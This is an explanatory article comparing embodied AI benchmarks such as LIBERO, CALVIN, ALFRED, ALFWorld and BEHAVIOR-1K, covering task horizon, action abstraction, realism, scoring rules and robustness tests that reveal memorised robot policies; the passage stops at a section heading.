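# How long-horizon embodied benchmarks differ from low-level control and text-planning benchmarks

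## What are the kinds of embodied benchmark, and what do horizon, abstraction and realism mean?

Embodied AI is the study of AI systems that perceive and act through a body. The body can be a real robot, but most benchmarks use a simulated one, usually in a simulated home. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (Deitke, Batra and colleagues, 2022) contrasts the field with passive tasks such as classifying images, where the answer to one image has no effect on the next. An embodied system's actions change what it sees and what it can do afterwards. If it slices the only apple in the kitchen, it can't complete a later step that needs a whole apple.

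An embodied benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a fixed scoring rule. Two benchmarks can both contain a chore like "put the bowl away" and test almost entirely different abilities. In one, the system types a short command that puts the bowl in the cabinet, while in another it has to steer two arms and a wheeled base through several minutes of continuous motion.

### Basic terms

The *agent* is the system under test. At each step it receives an *observation*, for example a camera image and the angles of the robot's joints, and returns an *action*. Its *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions, which in current systems is usually a neural network. An *episode* is one attempt at a task, from the starting arrangement to success or a cut-off.

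A *simulator* is the program that stores the virtual world, draws the camera images and computes what each action changes. Many simulators contain a *physics engine*, which calculates how bodies move, collide and slide. MuJoCo and PyBullet are common physics engines. A simulator can also skip the physics. When the agent issues "pick up", the program can attach the object to the agent's hand without simulating the grasp.

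*LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for robot arms, formally defines a task as (S, A, T, H, μ₀, R). S is the set of possible states of the world, and A is the set of actions. T gives the next state from the current state and action, and H is the maximum number of steps. The starting state is drawn from the distribution μ₀. R would normally be a reward, but *LIBERO* replaces it with a goal test g, which returns 1 when the goal holds and 0 otherwise. The agent needs a policy that maximizes the expected sum of g over the H steps. Since the simulation stops once the goal holds, this amounts to reaching a goal state within H steps.

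The agent usually does not see the state itself. Its observation leaves out whatever is inside closed cupboards or behind the camera, a condition known as *partial observability*. This is why a household agent has to search for things and remember where it saw them. Liu and colleagues handle it by letting the policy use the whole history of observations so far in place of the state. Shridhar, Han and colleagues (2019) used a planning program with complete knowledge of each room to produce the example solutions in *ALFRED*, a benchmark of household instructions, but the agents they test see only what their own camera shows.

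A *vision-language model* (VLM), such as GPT-5, takes images and text and produces text. It needs separate software to turn that text into actions. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) takes images and an instruction and produces motor commands directly. One example is π0.5, which is supplied as a baseline to 2026 entrants in the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition in simulated housework.

*PDDL*, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is a notation for stating which facts an action needs and which facts it changes. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) uses four facts to describe a player at a closed microwave: at(player, microwave), in(mug, microwave), closed(microwave) and openable(microwave). The action "open microwave" only replaces closed(microwave) with open(microwave). The description contains no hinge, handle or weight. Benchmark designers use PDDL and similar languages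 to lay out scenes and check whether the agent has reached the goal, even in benchmarks where the agent never sees them.

### Four kinds of benchmark

In a **manipulation suite**, the agent itself controls a robot arm or body inside a physics simulation. LIBERO has 130 tasks, whose instructions Liu and colleagues built from phrases in Ego4D, a large collection of annotated recordings of everyday human activity. Human operators steered the simulated arm to record 50 example solutions for each task. The tasks are small, such as putting both the soup and the tomato sauce in the basket, or turning on the stove and putting the pot on it. *CALVIN* (2021) gives instructions one after another, such as opening a drawer, picking up a blue block and pushing the block into the drawer. Its standard test, as *Diffusion Trajectory-guided Policy for Long-horizon Robot Manipulation* (2025) describes it, uses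 1,000 chains of five instructions drawn from 34 tasks. All the tasks take place on one tabletop, simulated in PyBullet according to *Chain of World* (2026).

In an **instruction-following benchmark**, the agent is placed in a room, sees first-person images and chooses from a short list of ready-made actions. ALFRED is the standard example. It covers seven types of chore across 120 rooms, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. Crowdworkers watched 8,055 example solutions and wrote 25,743 sets of instructions for them, each with an overall goal and step-by-step directions. The agent has 13 actions, including MoveAhead, Open and Pickup. To act on an object, it must also mark that object's pixels in the image. The simulator then carries out the action.

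A **text or program benchmark** also gives the agent no images. In VirtualHome, an activity is a program, a list of steps for a simulated character to carry out. ALFWorld turns six of ALFRED's seven chore types into a text adventure. It describes each ALFRED room in PDDL, and the TextWorld game engine turns that description into sentences and accepts typed commands. ALFWorld also keeps the original simulator, so each chore exists in both text and simulated form, and an agent can train in one and be tested in the other.

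A **long-horizon household benchmark** sets a whole activity with many dependent steps. According to the BEHAVIOR Challenge, BEHAVIOR-1K defines 1,000 everyday activities in 50 scenes and runs them in OmniGibson, a simulator that handles solid objects, cloth-like objects and fluids. The challenge's *call for participation* lists tasks such as washing dog toys and making a pizza. The competition used 50 activities in 2025 and 100 in 2026. LongAct, from *When Robots Do the Chores* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), has 300 episodes that average nine goals each. In one episode, the robot must set up a study with a laptop and a mug of writing utensils on the desk, a cup of coffee, and the lamp on.

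BEHAVIOR-1K and LongAct belong together because both have long tasks. Their controls have little in common, since an agent in BEHAVIOR-1K moves joints while an agent in LongAct picks from a menu adapted from ALFRED, so other papers sort the field differently. *CookBench* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which presents a cooking benchmark, classes BEHAVIOR as "short-horizon manipulation" because it involves fine physical control. That label fits BEHAVIOR's level of control but fits its task length poorly, as its human demonstrations now average almost six minutes. The disagreement is easier to handle if task length and level of control are treated as separate properties.

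### Horizon, abstraction and realism

**Horizon** is the length of a task, and it is meaningful only with a unit. In LIBERO, 500 steps are 25 seconds of arm movement, because the arm receives 20 commands a second. In LongAct, Zhu and colleagues say a person needs roughly 500 steps to complete a nine-part routine across several rooms. Even within one benchmark, the length depends on what is counted. An ALFRED demonstration averages 50 discrete actions, which group into about 7.5 subgoals such as "go to the fridge" and satisfy about 2.5 goal conditions. Published comparisons sometimes mix units, which is how BEHAVIOR-1K can appear in Zhu and colleagues' comparison with an average of 150 steps.

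A step limit is another separate quantity, and it depends partly on the tester's choice. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) ends episodes in LIBERO's Spatial suite after 220 steps, while *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) allows 280.

**Abstraction** is how much of the perceiving and moving the benchmark does for the agent. The agent may receive only raw camera images, images plus the true distance to every point and the true outline of every object, or a sentence that names what is there. Its actions, from least to most abstract, may be target angles for each joint, small displacements of the robot's hand, commands such as MoveAhead, or "go to fridge". LIBERO is slightly above the bottom of this range of actions because the agent chooses where the hand should go and a controller works out the joint angles.

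The two sides can vary separately. LongAct agents must walk 5 centimetres at a time, yet they receive true depth and object outlines. Zhu and colleagues defend this by saying that both are well-studied problems with mature solutions. That is a fair simplification for a test of planning, but a real robot has to estimate both and will get some estimates wrong. *Privileged information* is information taken directly from the simulator's internal state. The BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Evaluation and Rules* page bans it during testing, so agents can't receive true object outlines, object positions or the robot's global position. A benchmark's *action interface* is the full specification of what an agent receives and may send.

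**Realism** covers four things that are easy to run together.

*Visual realism* is how closely the images resemble what a camera would record in a real home.

*Physical realism* is how closely objects and the robot's own body behave like real ones. Shridhar and colleagues give an example of where ALFWorld lacks it. The text game lets a player put a large pot into a small microwave, but the three-dimensional simulator does not. Physical realism also includes noise. In 2020 the organisers of a navigation contest reviewed by Deitke and colleagues removed the robot's perfect position sensor and added errors to its sensing and movement, so that the simulation would better match a real robot called LoCoBot.

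*Task realism* is how closely the tasks and their wording match what people would ask for. ALFWorld's training goals come from templates like "put a clean {obj} in {recep}". ALFWorld also tests goals that people wrote for the same chores, which contain 66 verbs and 189 nouns that the templates never use.

*Timing realism* is whether the world keeps moving while the agent computes its next action. Most simulators pause, including the BEHAVIOR Challenge's, which stops until the policy returns an action. The challenge's rules do limit total computing time, though. Each episode is allowed one and a half times as many simulator steps as the average human demonstration, and one second of computing time per allowed step. At 30 steps a second, a chore that takes people six minutes on average comes with about four and a half hours of computing time.

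A benchmark can do well on some of these and badly on others. For example, OmniGibson simulates fluids, but that doesn't show whether a policy could react fast enough to use a real tap.

### One chore at three levels

The instruction "clean some bowl and put it in cabinet" follows one of ALFWorld's templates. Suppose the bowl is on the dining table and the cabinet is closed.

**As a text game**, the chore takes about ten commands. The opening message lists the furniture and appliances in the kitchen but not what is on or inside them, as a transcript in *SEED* (2026) shows, so the agent has to search. It uses three commands to check countertops 1, 2 and 3 and finds no bowl. It then goes to the dining table, where the game reports a bowl. It takes the bowl, goes to the sink, cleans the bowl, goes to cabinet 1, opens it and puts the bowl inside.

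Cleaning is a single command, "clean bowl 1 with sinkbasin 1", and in a transcript from *Competence-Aware AI Agents with Metacognition for Unknown Situations and Environments (MUSE)* (2024) the reply is that the bowl is now clean. The agent decides where to search and in what order, and it has to know that washing comes before storing. Common sense about kitchens helps. In a similar game in *ReAct* (2022), a language model looking for a knife first lists the places where one is likely to be and then checks them one by one. The simulator does everything else, including recognising and naming every object, moving the agent across the room, grasping the bowl without ever dropping it, and running the tap.

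**In an ALFRED-style simulator**, the same chore takes dozens of discrete actions. "Go to the sink" becomes a string of MoveAhead, RotateLeft and RotateRight, and the agent may need LookDown before it can see the basin. Cleaning the bowl takes four actions: Put it in the sink, ToggleOn the tap, ToggleOff the tap and Pickup the bowl. With the first Pickup at the table, and Open, Put and Close at the cabinet, the chore needs eight actions on objects, and nearly all the rest are walking and looking. Bumping into furniture or marking the wrong object counts as a failed action, and ALFRED ends an episode after more than ten of these.

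The agent makes every decision it made in the text game, and must also recognise a bowl in an image, mark its pixels, find a route and stop close enough to reach it. The simulator matches the marked pixels to the object that overlaps them best. Deitke and colleagues explain that the simulator then completes the grasp, provided the agent is near the object and looking at it. The agent therefore doesn't have to choose a grip or keep the bowl from slipping.

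**Under motor control**, the chore takes thousands of control steps. LIBERO contains a task close to the chore's final stage: "put the black bowl in the bottom drawer of the cabinet and close it". According to *WorldFailBench* (2026), the task succeeds when the bowl is inside the drawer and the drawer is closed, and the limit is 520 control steps, or 26 seconds at 20 steps a second. The agent sees the scene through one fixed camera and one on the arm, according to *VLA-OS* (2025). Each command is seven numbers: three for moving the hand, three for turning it and one for the gripper. A value of 1 is a command to move 5 centimetres or turn half a radian.

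That is only the storing, by an arm that stays at its table. The full chore adds a search of the kitchen, two trips across it and a wash. If it took two minutes at 30 commands a second, the robot would receive 3,600 commands. He, Ye and colleagues (2026), who took second place in the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, report in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* that the competition's human demonstrations last 351.54 seconds on average, or roughly 10,500 control steps at 30 steps a second. Each step in their system consists of 23 numbers: three for the velocity of the base, four for the torso, seven for each arm and one for each gripper.

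A policy can predict several moves at once. The model from He and colleagues predicts 32 at a time, about two seconds of motion. Through these moves, the agent still has to determine where to stand, how to bring the gripper to the rim of the bowl, how to carry it level, how to work the tap and how to open a cabinet door with one hand full. The simulator computes contacts and forces, and its controllers drive the joints towards the positions the agent requested, but it offers no other help. The agent must also make all the decisions from the text game, without being given a list of the objects in the room.

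### Seven benchmarks side by side

The table lists seven representative benchmarks. Lengths are in different units, so they cannot all be compared directly. The VirtualHome figure comes from Zhu and colleagues, and the ALFWorld average comes from Cai and colleagues, who count high-level steps. The BEHAVIOR-1K row describes the 2026 competition with its default robot.

| Benchmark | What the agent receives | What the agent sends | Typical length | Form of the goal |
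|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | Two camera views, joint and gripper readings | Seven numbers, 20 times a second | Limit of 220 to 520 control steps (11 to 26 seconds) | One sentence; the simulator checks a list of facts such as In(bowl, drawer) |
| CALVIN | Fixed and gripper cameras with depth, a touch image, joint readings | Seven numbers per control step | Chain of five short tasks | One sentence per task |
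| ALFRED | First-person camera images | One of 13 discrete actions, with a pixel mask for actions on objects | About 50 discrete actions | One sentence plus step-by-step directions; PDDL goal conditions |
| VirtualHome | A description in words or a video, with no first-person camera | A program of ready-made steps | About 11 program steps | An activity described in words or shown on video |
| ALFWorld | Sentences about the agent's current location | Typed commands | About 6 high-level steps; limit of 50 commands in training | A template sentence; PDDL goal conditions |
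| BEHAVIOR-1K | Head and wrist cameras with depth, joint readings | 23 numbers, 30 times a second | About 10,500 control steps (352 seconds) | A named activity; goal conditions in BDDL, a notation modelled on PDDL |
| LongAct | First-person images with true depth and object outlines | One of 15 discrete actions, or Stop | More than 500 steps for a person | A free-form request with about nine goals; a checklist of final object states |

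## What do physics-based manipulation suites measure, and what do they leave out?

Manipulation suites such as LIBERO and CALVIN measure motor skill. The policy must move a simulated arm precisely enough to finish a short task, and the designers decide almost everything else in advance. By 2026 the best policies succeed nearly every time on the most popular suites. But a policy can score well on LIBERO by roughly repeating movements from its training data, so a high score is weaker evidence of skill than it looks.

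### How a suite works

In the LIBERO task "open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it", a scene file lists the objects and gives each one a small region of the table to start in. In the example Liu and colleagues print, the bowl starts somewhere in a square 5 centimetres wide and the cabinet in a square 2 centimetres wide, always facing the same way. The simulator picks a point in each region, so episodes differ slightly but look the same to a person.

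The policy then steers the gripper to the bowl, and the physics engine computes the contact. If the fingers close off-centre, the bowl can tip or slide away.

An episode counts as a success as soon as the programmed goal test is met, and such tests can be crude. In RoboEval, a suite of two-armed tasks, a tray that rises 2.3 centimetres for a single frame counts as lifted, according to *Off-Policy RL with Online Inference Tuning* (Larchenko, 2026).

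Most policies learn from demonstrations, such as the 50 that come with each LIBERO task. The usual training method is *behavioural cloning*, which adjusts the policy π to minimise

Σ L(π(o≤t; T), a_t)

over all time steps t of all demonstrations. Here o≤t is everything the robot has observed so far, T is the task, a_t is the action the person took, and L measures how far the policy's action is from it. Testers then run the policy on the same tasks. The usual test covers 40 of LIBERO's tasks, with 50 attempts at each from official starting states, as *PAIR* (2026) describes. That makes 2,000 attempts.

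### From running robots to chains of instructions

The early physics-based tests had no objects to handle. In the MuJoCo tasks that OpenAI released in 2016 as part of its Gym toolkit, a simulated one-legged hopper or two-legged walker earns reward for moving forward, for up to 1,000 steps. The only goal is to keep going without falling.

Meta-World used a robot arm at a table instead of a legged body and offered 50 tasks, such as pressing a button or opening a drawer. Its policies normally receive object positions as numbers, so they don't need camera images. RLBench added camera images and a motion planner that can produce as many demonstrations as a researcher wants. robosuite let researchers swap the robot, the controller or the objects, and Liu and colleagues later built LIBERO on it. ManiSkill focused on objects with varied shapes. In *VLABench*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues count about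 2,600 objects in ManiSkill, compared with 75 in LIBERO.

| Suite | Tasks | Episode length | Usual training and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (2019) | 50 | Up to 500 steps | Trial and error with a reward at each step; some versions test on held-out tasks |
| RLBench (2019) | 100 | Varies by task | Demonstrations from a motion planner |
| robosuite (2020) | 9 in its 2020 release | 500 steps (25 seconds) | Trial and error, or human demonstrations |
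| CALVIN (2021) | 34 | Five instructions, up to 360 steps (12 seconds) each | 24 hours of recorded free play; test in an unseen room |
| ManiSkill2 (2023) | 20 families | 200 steps for most tasks | Demonstrations; some tests use unseen object shapes |
| LIBERO (2023) | 130, of which 40 in the usual test | 220 to 520 steps (11 to 26 seconds) | 50 human demonstrations per task; test on the same tasks |

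*CALVIN* was designed for longer tasks. Three untrained people played with the simulated arm through a virtual-reality headset for 24 hours, told only to explore without dropping objects off the table. The researchers attached written instructions to about 1% of this data. In the hardest test, the policy trains in three environments and acts in a fourth, where the surfaces look different and the drawer, sliding door, button and switch are in new places.

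In one of the test's five-instruction chains, the policy must turn on a light, open the drawer, push the blue block, pick it up and place it behind the sliding door. The policy receives one instruction at a time, and the program gives it the next only after checking that the current one is done. A failure ends the chain. The policy therefore has to work from whatever arrangement of objects its earlier actions left, but it never has to decide which task comes next.

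The score is the average number of instructions completed per chain, from 0 to 5. If each instruction succeeded independently with probability p, the average would be p + p² + p³ + p⁴ + p⁵. At p = 0.93, the average would be about 4.0, even though about 30% of chains would fail before the end. The first baseline, in 2021, did far worse, completing 53.9% of single instructions and performing poorly on chains.

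Liu and colleagues designed LIBERO to study lifelong learning. A policy learned tasks one after another, lost access to the earlier demonstrations, and was scored on how quickly it learned new tasks and how much it forgot. Most later work on VLAs uses LIBERO as a much easier test, training on all of a suite's demonstrations at once and reporting the success rate on the same tasks.

### Where scores stand in 2026

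*The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of 582 papers, found several models above 98% on LIBERO and above 4.0 on CALVIN. The leading LIBERO models are within about two percentage points of each other. If a model's true success rate is 98%, chance alone can shift its score over 2,000 attempts by about 0.6 points either way, and the gap between two such models by about 0.9. Scores also vary with the random seeds and the saved version of the model tested. Only 16.7% of the surveyed papers give any estimate of uncertainty, so readers usually can't tell whether a new record is an improvement.

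Top scores were also near the ceiling in the RoboEval Challenge, a more careful test held at the 2026 Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL). Its eight two-arm tasks include lifting a pot while keeping it level, passing a rod from one hand to the other, and turning two handwheels. Each episode has a time limit of 10 to 40 seconds, and a random seed sets the objects' positions and angles. Larchenko won with a 99.3% success rate on 1,000 unpublished seeds per task, and the next two teams reached 99.1% and 98.9%.

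With success this common, RoboEval ranks policies partly on how they move. For each task, the outcome O is 0.7 times the success rate plus 0.3 times the share of intermediate stages reached. The score is then

0.4·O + O·(0.3·S + 0.2·E + 0.1·C)

where S, E and C rate safety, efficiency and coordination against the median successful human demonstration. Larchenko scored 0.988 out of 1. He calls the tasks close to saturated and recommends that a second version have longer tasks, more distracting objects, and disturbances from which the policy must recover.

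### What the tasks ask for

These are real motor achievements, but the requests are simple. In all ten tasks of LIBERO's Spatial suite, the robot has to put a bowl on a plate, and the only difficulty in the instruction is which of two identical bowls to take. In the Object suite, the robot picks up one item and puts it in a basket. The Goal suite keeps the objects and their arrangement fixed and varies the request. Even the Long suite averages only 1.6 object placements per task, according to *LADDER* (2026).

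Larchenko's winning policy receives a learned label for one of the eight tasks instead of a written instruction. This is sensible because eight labels carry all the information that the instructions would.

General reasoning does not replace motor skill in these suites. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) reports that a vision-language model trained only on LIBERO averaged 74.4% when allowed to reason at length and 21.9% when allowed little reasoning. Even with long reasoning, it scored 53.2% on the Long suite, where a third of its episodes ended because it had used up its budget of 256,000 tokens, the units of text and image that the model processes. Small policies with no written reasoning score over 90% on the same suite.

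### What happens when testers change the scene

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, observed that LIBERO's test repeats the training tasks with the same instructions, objects, surroundings and goals. Only the starting positions differ, by amounts too small to notice. They suspected that policies had memorised movements, and simple experiments supported this. When they swapped the salad dressing for a can of alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup, although the instruction still named the dressing. When they removed the dressing, the arm closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. Replacing the instruction with "xxx" left the movement almost unchanged.

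They then changed one factor at a time across the 40 tasks. Recolouring or resizing objects lowered scores only slightly. When objects swapped positions, OpenVLA (an open VLA) and π0 (the predecessor of π0.5) fell from over 90% in the standard test to zero on all four suites. π0.5 scored between 8% and 38%, depending on the suite.

LIBERO-PRO's overall average hides this collapse. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) points out that OpenVLA averages 52% even though it solved none of the episodes with exchanged positions or changed tasks. The paper also reports a problem with the tests of new wording and new goals. The usual evaluation scripts take the instruction from a file name, which stays the same when the task changes. A policy can therefore receive the old instruction while the program checks for the new goal. In a re-evaluation posted online, π0.5 rose from 4% to 26% on changed tasks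 once it received the right instruction. This flaw doesn't affect the results for moved objects, which are the strongest part of the evidence.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change. The table gives success rates in per cent for two of them. OpenVLA-OFT is a retrained version of OpenVLA that also uses a camera on the arm's wrist.

| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
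|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1 | 94.2 |
| Position or view of the fixed camera | 59.7 | 15.8 |
| Starting pose of the arm | 37.2 | 6.6 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 61.0 |
| Object layout | 77.1 | 70.4 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 79.6 |
| Background | 92.4 | 78.5 |

π0 scored 70.4% under a changed layout in Fei and colleagues' tests and zero on LIBERO-PRO, but the two tests change the layout differently. Fei and colleagues' "layout" category includes both adding objects to the table and moving the target. π0 performed well with the extra objects and much worse when the target moved. LIBERO-PRO swaps the positions of objects, which is a larger change.

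New wording caused fairly small losses because OpenVLA-OFT had learned which movement belongs to which scene and made little use of the instruction. When Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, the model's success hardly changed on the Object suite and fell sharply only on the Long suite. When they replaced the target, for example by asking for tomato sauce in a scene where training had always asked for alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the arm often went for the original item.

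π0.5 adjusts its movement to what it sees rather than simply replaying a recording, but only near the positions it saw in training. Singh and Kanjilal moved the target object in the Object suite by measured distances. π0.5 solved every episode with the object in its usual place, about 91% with a shift of 7 centimetres and 60% at 14 centimetres, but only roughly 9% at 28 centimetres and none at 35. A policy that only replayed a recording would have failed much sooner, because a gripper that misses by 14 centimetres can't grasp the object.

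Singh and Kanjilal also show that the narrow training data is a large part of the problem. They cut LIBERO's human demonstrations into segments, adapted these to scenes with moved and rotated objects, and kept the ones that still worked in simulation. This gave 132,610 training examples. Their policy, RageVLA, also receives a list of objects with estimated positions. It has about a fifteenth as many parameters as π0.5, yet it averages 59% when objects exchange places, against 21% for π0.5. With the target 28 centimetres away, it succeeded in 86.5% of episodes along one direction of the table and 49.5% along the other. When they deliberately gave it wrong positions, its success in the original scenes fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, which shows that it relied on the position estimates. They didn't test the new data and the object list separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

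Newer models have narrowed the gap. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 98.2% on standard LIBERO and 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus, while a model in *RoboSeed* (2026) dropped from 96.75% to 80.03% across all 10,030 altered versions with no extra training. The lack of extra training matters because LIBERO-Plus comes with its own training set of more than 20,000 successful examples (*See What Matters*, 2026), and the test is much less novel to a model that has trained on altered scenes.

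The most recent successor, *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), tests a wider range of faults. It applied 22 changes at three strengths to seven models, and success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. Blocking part of the camera's view did the most damage, reducing success to a third of its normal level on average. Delayed commands cut success by about half. These averages hide differences between models. Adding a distracting second instruction reduced the success of OpenVLA-OFT and one other model almost to zero, while the other five kept at least 60% of their normal success.

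### Why keep a fixed test?

Fixed tests are still useful because they isolate motor skill and are reproducible. The objects are in view and the request is plain, so if a policy fails to lift a pot, the cause is probably its grip or movement rather than a misunderstanding or a bad plan. The failure would be harder to diagnose if the test also required planning. The survey accepts suites like LIBERO as reproducible tests of competence under controlled conditions, but objects to treating their scores as evidence that a robot is ready for use.

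Simulated tests are also easy to repeat. After the official RoboEval test of 50 episodes per task, the top three teams' scores were within 0.002 of each other, well within the noise. The organisers reran all three on 1,000 new seeds per task, or 8,000 episodes per team, and could then separate them with confidence. A laboratory with real robots can't run that many trials, and according to the survey, many studies on real robots make only 10 to 20 attempts per task.

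Both advantages are real, but the first depends on how much the starting positions vary. RoboEval changes positions and angles in every episode, and the winning policy succeeded on seeds that neither it nor its developer had seen, which is good evidence of skill at those eight tasks. Acquiring that skill took a lot of data. Larchenko's system generated around 200,000 artificial demonstrations and more than 240,000 attempts of its own. LIBERO's standard test varies so little that skill and memory give almost the same score, so researchers need one of the altered versions to tell them apart.

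### VLABench's attempt to add reasoning

Zhang and colleagues built VLABench because they thought existing suites tested skills and neglected knowledge and planning. It has 100 kinds of task, again for an arm at a table. The 60 *primitive* tasks last about 120 steps on average. One is to put the national flower of the Netherlands in a vase, which requires knowing that it is the tulip and recognising one. The 40 *composite* tasks last more than 500 steps and combine several skills. In one, the robot must turn over the face-down cards before choosing the best poker hand.

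The researchers trained five VLAs on 200 examples per task and tested them on five tasks per category, with 50 episodes per task. The table gives the success rates of the two strongest models.

| Test | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar objects and tasks | 13.2% | 9.2% |
| Unfamiliar kinds of object | 6.0% | 2.4% |
| Instructions that need common sense | 5.2% | 3.6% |
| Longer, indirect instructions | 3.6% | 6.8% |
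| New tasks with similar movements | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Composite tasks | 2.0% | 1.6% |

The failures in the composite row can't simply be read as failures of reasoning, because both models also failed nearly nine times out of ten or more in the first row, where the tasks were familiar and needed no special knowledge. Zhang and colleagues blame inaccurate basic movements for most of the failures. If a robot can't reliably pick up a card, we can't tell from its score whether it knows the rules of poker.

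VLABench has two scores that give a little more detail than the success rate. The *progress score* is the share of subtasks completed, and π0 averaged 12.8% on composite tasks. The *intention score* records whether the hand came within 15 centimetres of the right object. π0 scored 59.6% with plain instructions and 60.4% with instructions that needed common sense, although its success rate fell by more than half with the latter. The model may still have identified the right object and then handled it worse, but on a crowded table the hand could also have come within 15 centimetres of it while reaching for something else.

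The researchers also tested vision-language models on planning alone, without motor control. The models only had to write a plan from a library of ready-made skills such as "pick" and "pour". Most scored around 20 out of 100 on the complex tasks. These models, including GPT-4o, date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform. The method is still useful because it measures planning separately from movement, which a single success rate can't do.

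### What the suites leave out

The robot does not decide what needs doing in any of these suites. LIBERO's instruction names the object and its destination, and CALVIN supplies each new instruction at the right moment. VLABench leaves the most for the robot to work out, with requests such as preparing a desk for a Python assignment, but the robot is still given the request, and the necessary items are on the table.

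These suites also rarely require the robot to search for objects. The cameras in LIBERO and CALVIN cover the whole workspace, and a target is out of sight only when it is in a drawer or behind a sliding door that the instruction mentions. VLABench's face-down cards are a rare case in which the robot must act just to get information, though it already knows where the cards are.

Memory matters equally little in these suites. RageVLA chooses its actions from the instruction and the current camera images and arm position, with no record of earlier images, and it scores 96% on standard LIBERO. A robot tidying a house would need memory to keep track of which rooms it had finished and where it had last seen the scissors.

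Finally, the arms in LIBERO, CALVIN and RoboEval are fixed in place, so they never have to find a route, get through a doorway, or stop within reach of a shelf.

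## What does ALFRED measure, and what does its simulator do for the agent?

Unlike the fixed arms in LIBERO and CALVIN, an ALFRED agent walks around a room, looks for objects that are out of view and carries them between appliances. ALFRED measures whether the agent can find the right objects and act on them in the right order, but not whether it could physically pick them up.

### How the chores were made

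Shridhar and colleagues generated each chore from a short specification: a task type, an object, a destination and a room. One specification is to heat a potato and put it on the counter in kitchen 8. There are seven task types:

- put an object somewhere
- put two objects of the same kind somewhere
- put an object in a container, then move the container
- clean an object and put it somewhere
- heat an object and put it somewhere
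- cool an object and put it somewhere
- examine an object under a lamp

ALFRED's 120 rooms are split evenly between kitchens, bathrooms, bedrooms and living rooms. For each of 2,685 specifications, a program placed the agent and the objects at random three times, with one demonstration per placement, for a total of 8,055.

The planning program that produced each solution had access to the contents of every closed drawer, so it never had to search. If the simulated agent failed while carrying out the plan, for instance by opening a door onto itself, the researchers discarded the episode.

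Crowdworkers wrote the instructions last, with one step for each subgoal in the video, and other workers checked that the three descriptions of each video agreed. Every instruction therefore describes a solution that already worked, so the agent never faces an impossible request. Some of the wording is still odd. *EPO* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2024) mentions an instruction to pick up the dog from the desk, where the "dog" is a statue.

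ALFRED's leaderboard rules allow the agent only colour images and the written instructions during testing. Developers may use true depth, true object outlines and any other simulator data only in training.

### One chore, action by action

In one demonstration, the goal is to put a cooked potato slice on the counter. The potato is on a table, where a knife lies between a lettuce and an apple. The table below shows how the demonstration proceeds.

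| Stage | Actions | What the agent must get right | What the simulator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the knife | Rotate and MoveAhead to the table, Pickup | Work out that slicing needs a knife, find one, mark its pixels | Completes the grasp |
| Slice the potato | Slice | Mark the potato and not the apple | Cuts it into slices |
| Free the hand | Walk to the counter, Put | Remember that it can hold only one object | Finds a place for the knife |
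| Take a slice | Walk back to the table, Pickup | Remember where the potato was | Completes the grasp |
| Cook it | Walk to the microwave, LookUp, Open, Put, Close, ToggleOn, ToggleOff, Open, Pickup, Close | Do eight actions in the right order | Changes the slice's state to heated |
| Deliver it | Walk to the counter, Put | Carry the heated slice, not another one | Sets it down |
| End | Stop | Recognise that the task is done | Checks the goal conditions |

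The chore takes 13 actions on objects, each with its own pixel mask, and many more for walking and looking. The agent can repair most mistakes. If it forgets to heat the slice, it can go back to the microwave. The exception is slicing, which it can't undo.

ALFRED's simulator leaves out almost all of the physical side of cooking. The agent doesn't choose a cutting angle, temperature or cooking time. The simulator also responds to the same actions in the same way every time, which a real gripper would not. The leaderboard depends on this, because entrants submit a recorded list of actions and the server replays it to calculate the score.

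A comparison by Zhao and colleagues shows how little skill the interactions need. They tested a language model trained to choose individual actions against a fixed, hand-written program, using the same subgoal planner for both. On tasks in unfamiliar rooms, the program succeeded 53.8% of the time and the best version of the model 55.4%. A model trained only to imitate the demonstrations, without feedback from the environment, succeeded 29.1% of the time. It often tried to take objects out of closed drawers, because few demonstrations had required opening one first.

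Deitke and colleagues say ALFRED deliberately leaves out motor control to focus on high-level task planning. Later results make it less clear how much planning ALFRED tests.

### How ALFRED scores an attempt

*Full-task success* is 1 if every goal condition holds at the end of the episode and 0 otherwise. *Goal-condition success* is the fraction of conditions that hold. The potato chore has four:

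1. A potato is sliced.
2. A potato slice is heated.
3. A potato slice is on a counter.
4. The slice on the counter is the heated one.

An agent that slices the potato and puts a cold slice on the counter meets the first and third conditions, so it scores 50%. The knife's final position doesn't matter. Any counter will do, even though one worker's instructions ask for the slice to go in front of a blue plate. The agent in *ESCAPE* (Qian, He and colleagues, 2026) takes advantage of this by recognising categories of object, such as "potato", without trying to tell one potato from another.

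Both measures also have a *path-length-weighted* version, which penalises wasted actions. If s is the score, L* the number of actions in the demonstration and L the number the agent took, the weighted score is

s × L* / max(L*, L)

An agent that succeeds with twice as many actions as the demonstration gets half credit. This penalty is harsh because the planner that made the demonstrations had access to every object's location, while the agent has to search for the objects.

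ALFRED reports separate scores for *seen* rooms, which also appear in the training data, and *unseen* rooms, which do not. The chores are new in both cases. The official test has 1,533 instructions in 107 seen rooms and 1,529 in only eight unseen rooms. Each demonstration has about three sets of instructions, so the unseen test contains around 510 different episodes. The unseen validation set, which developers use for their own experiments, has four rooms. Unseen rooms test generalisation much better than LIBERO's nearly identical starting positions do, but with so few rooms, one unusual kitchen could affect many episodes.

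### The first results

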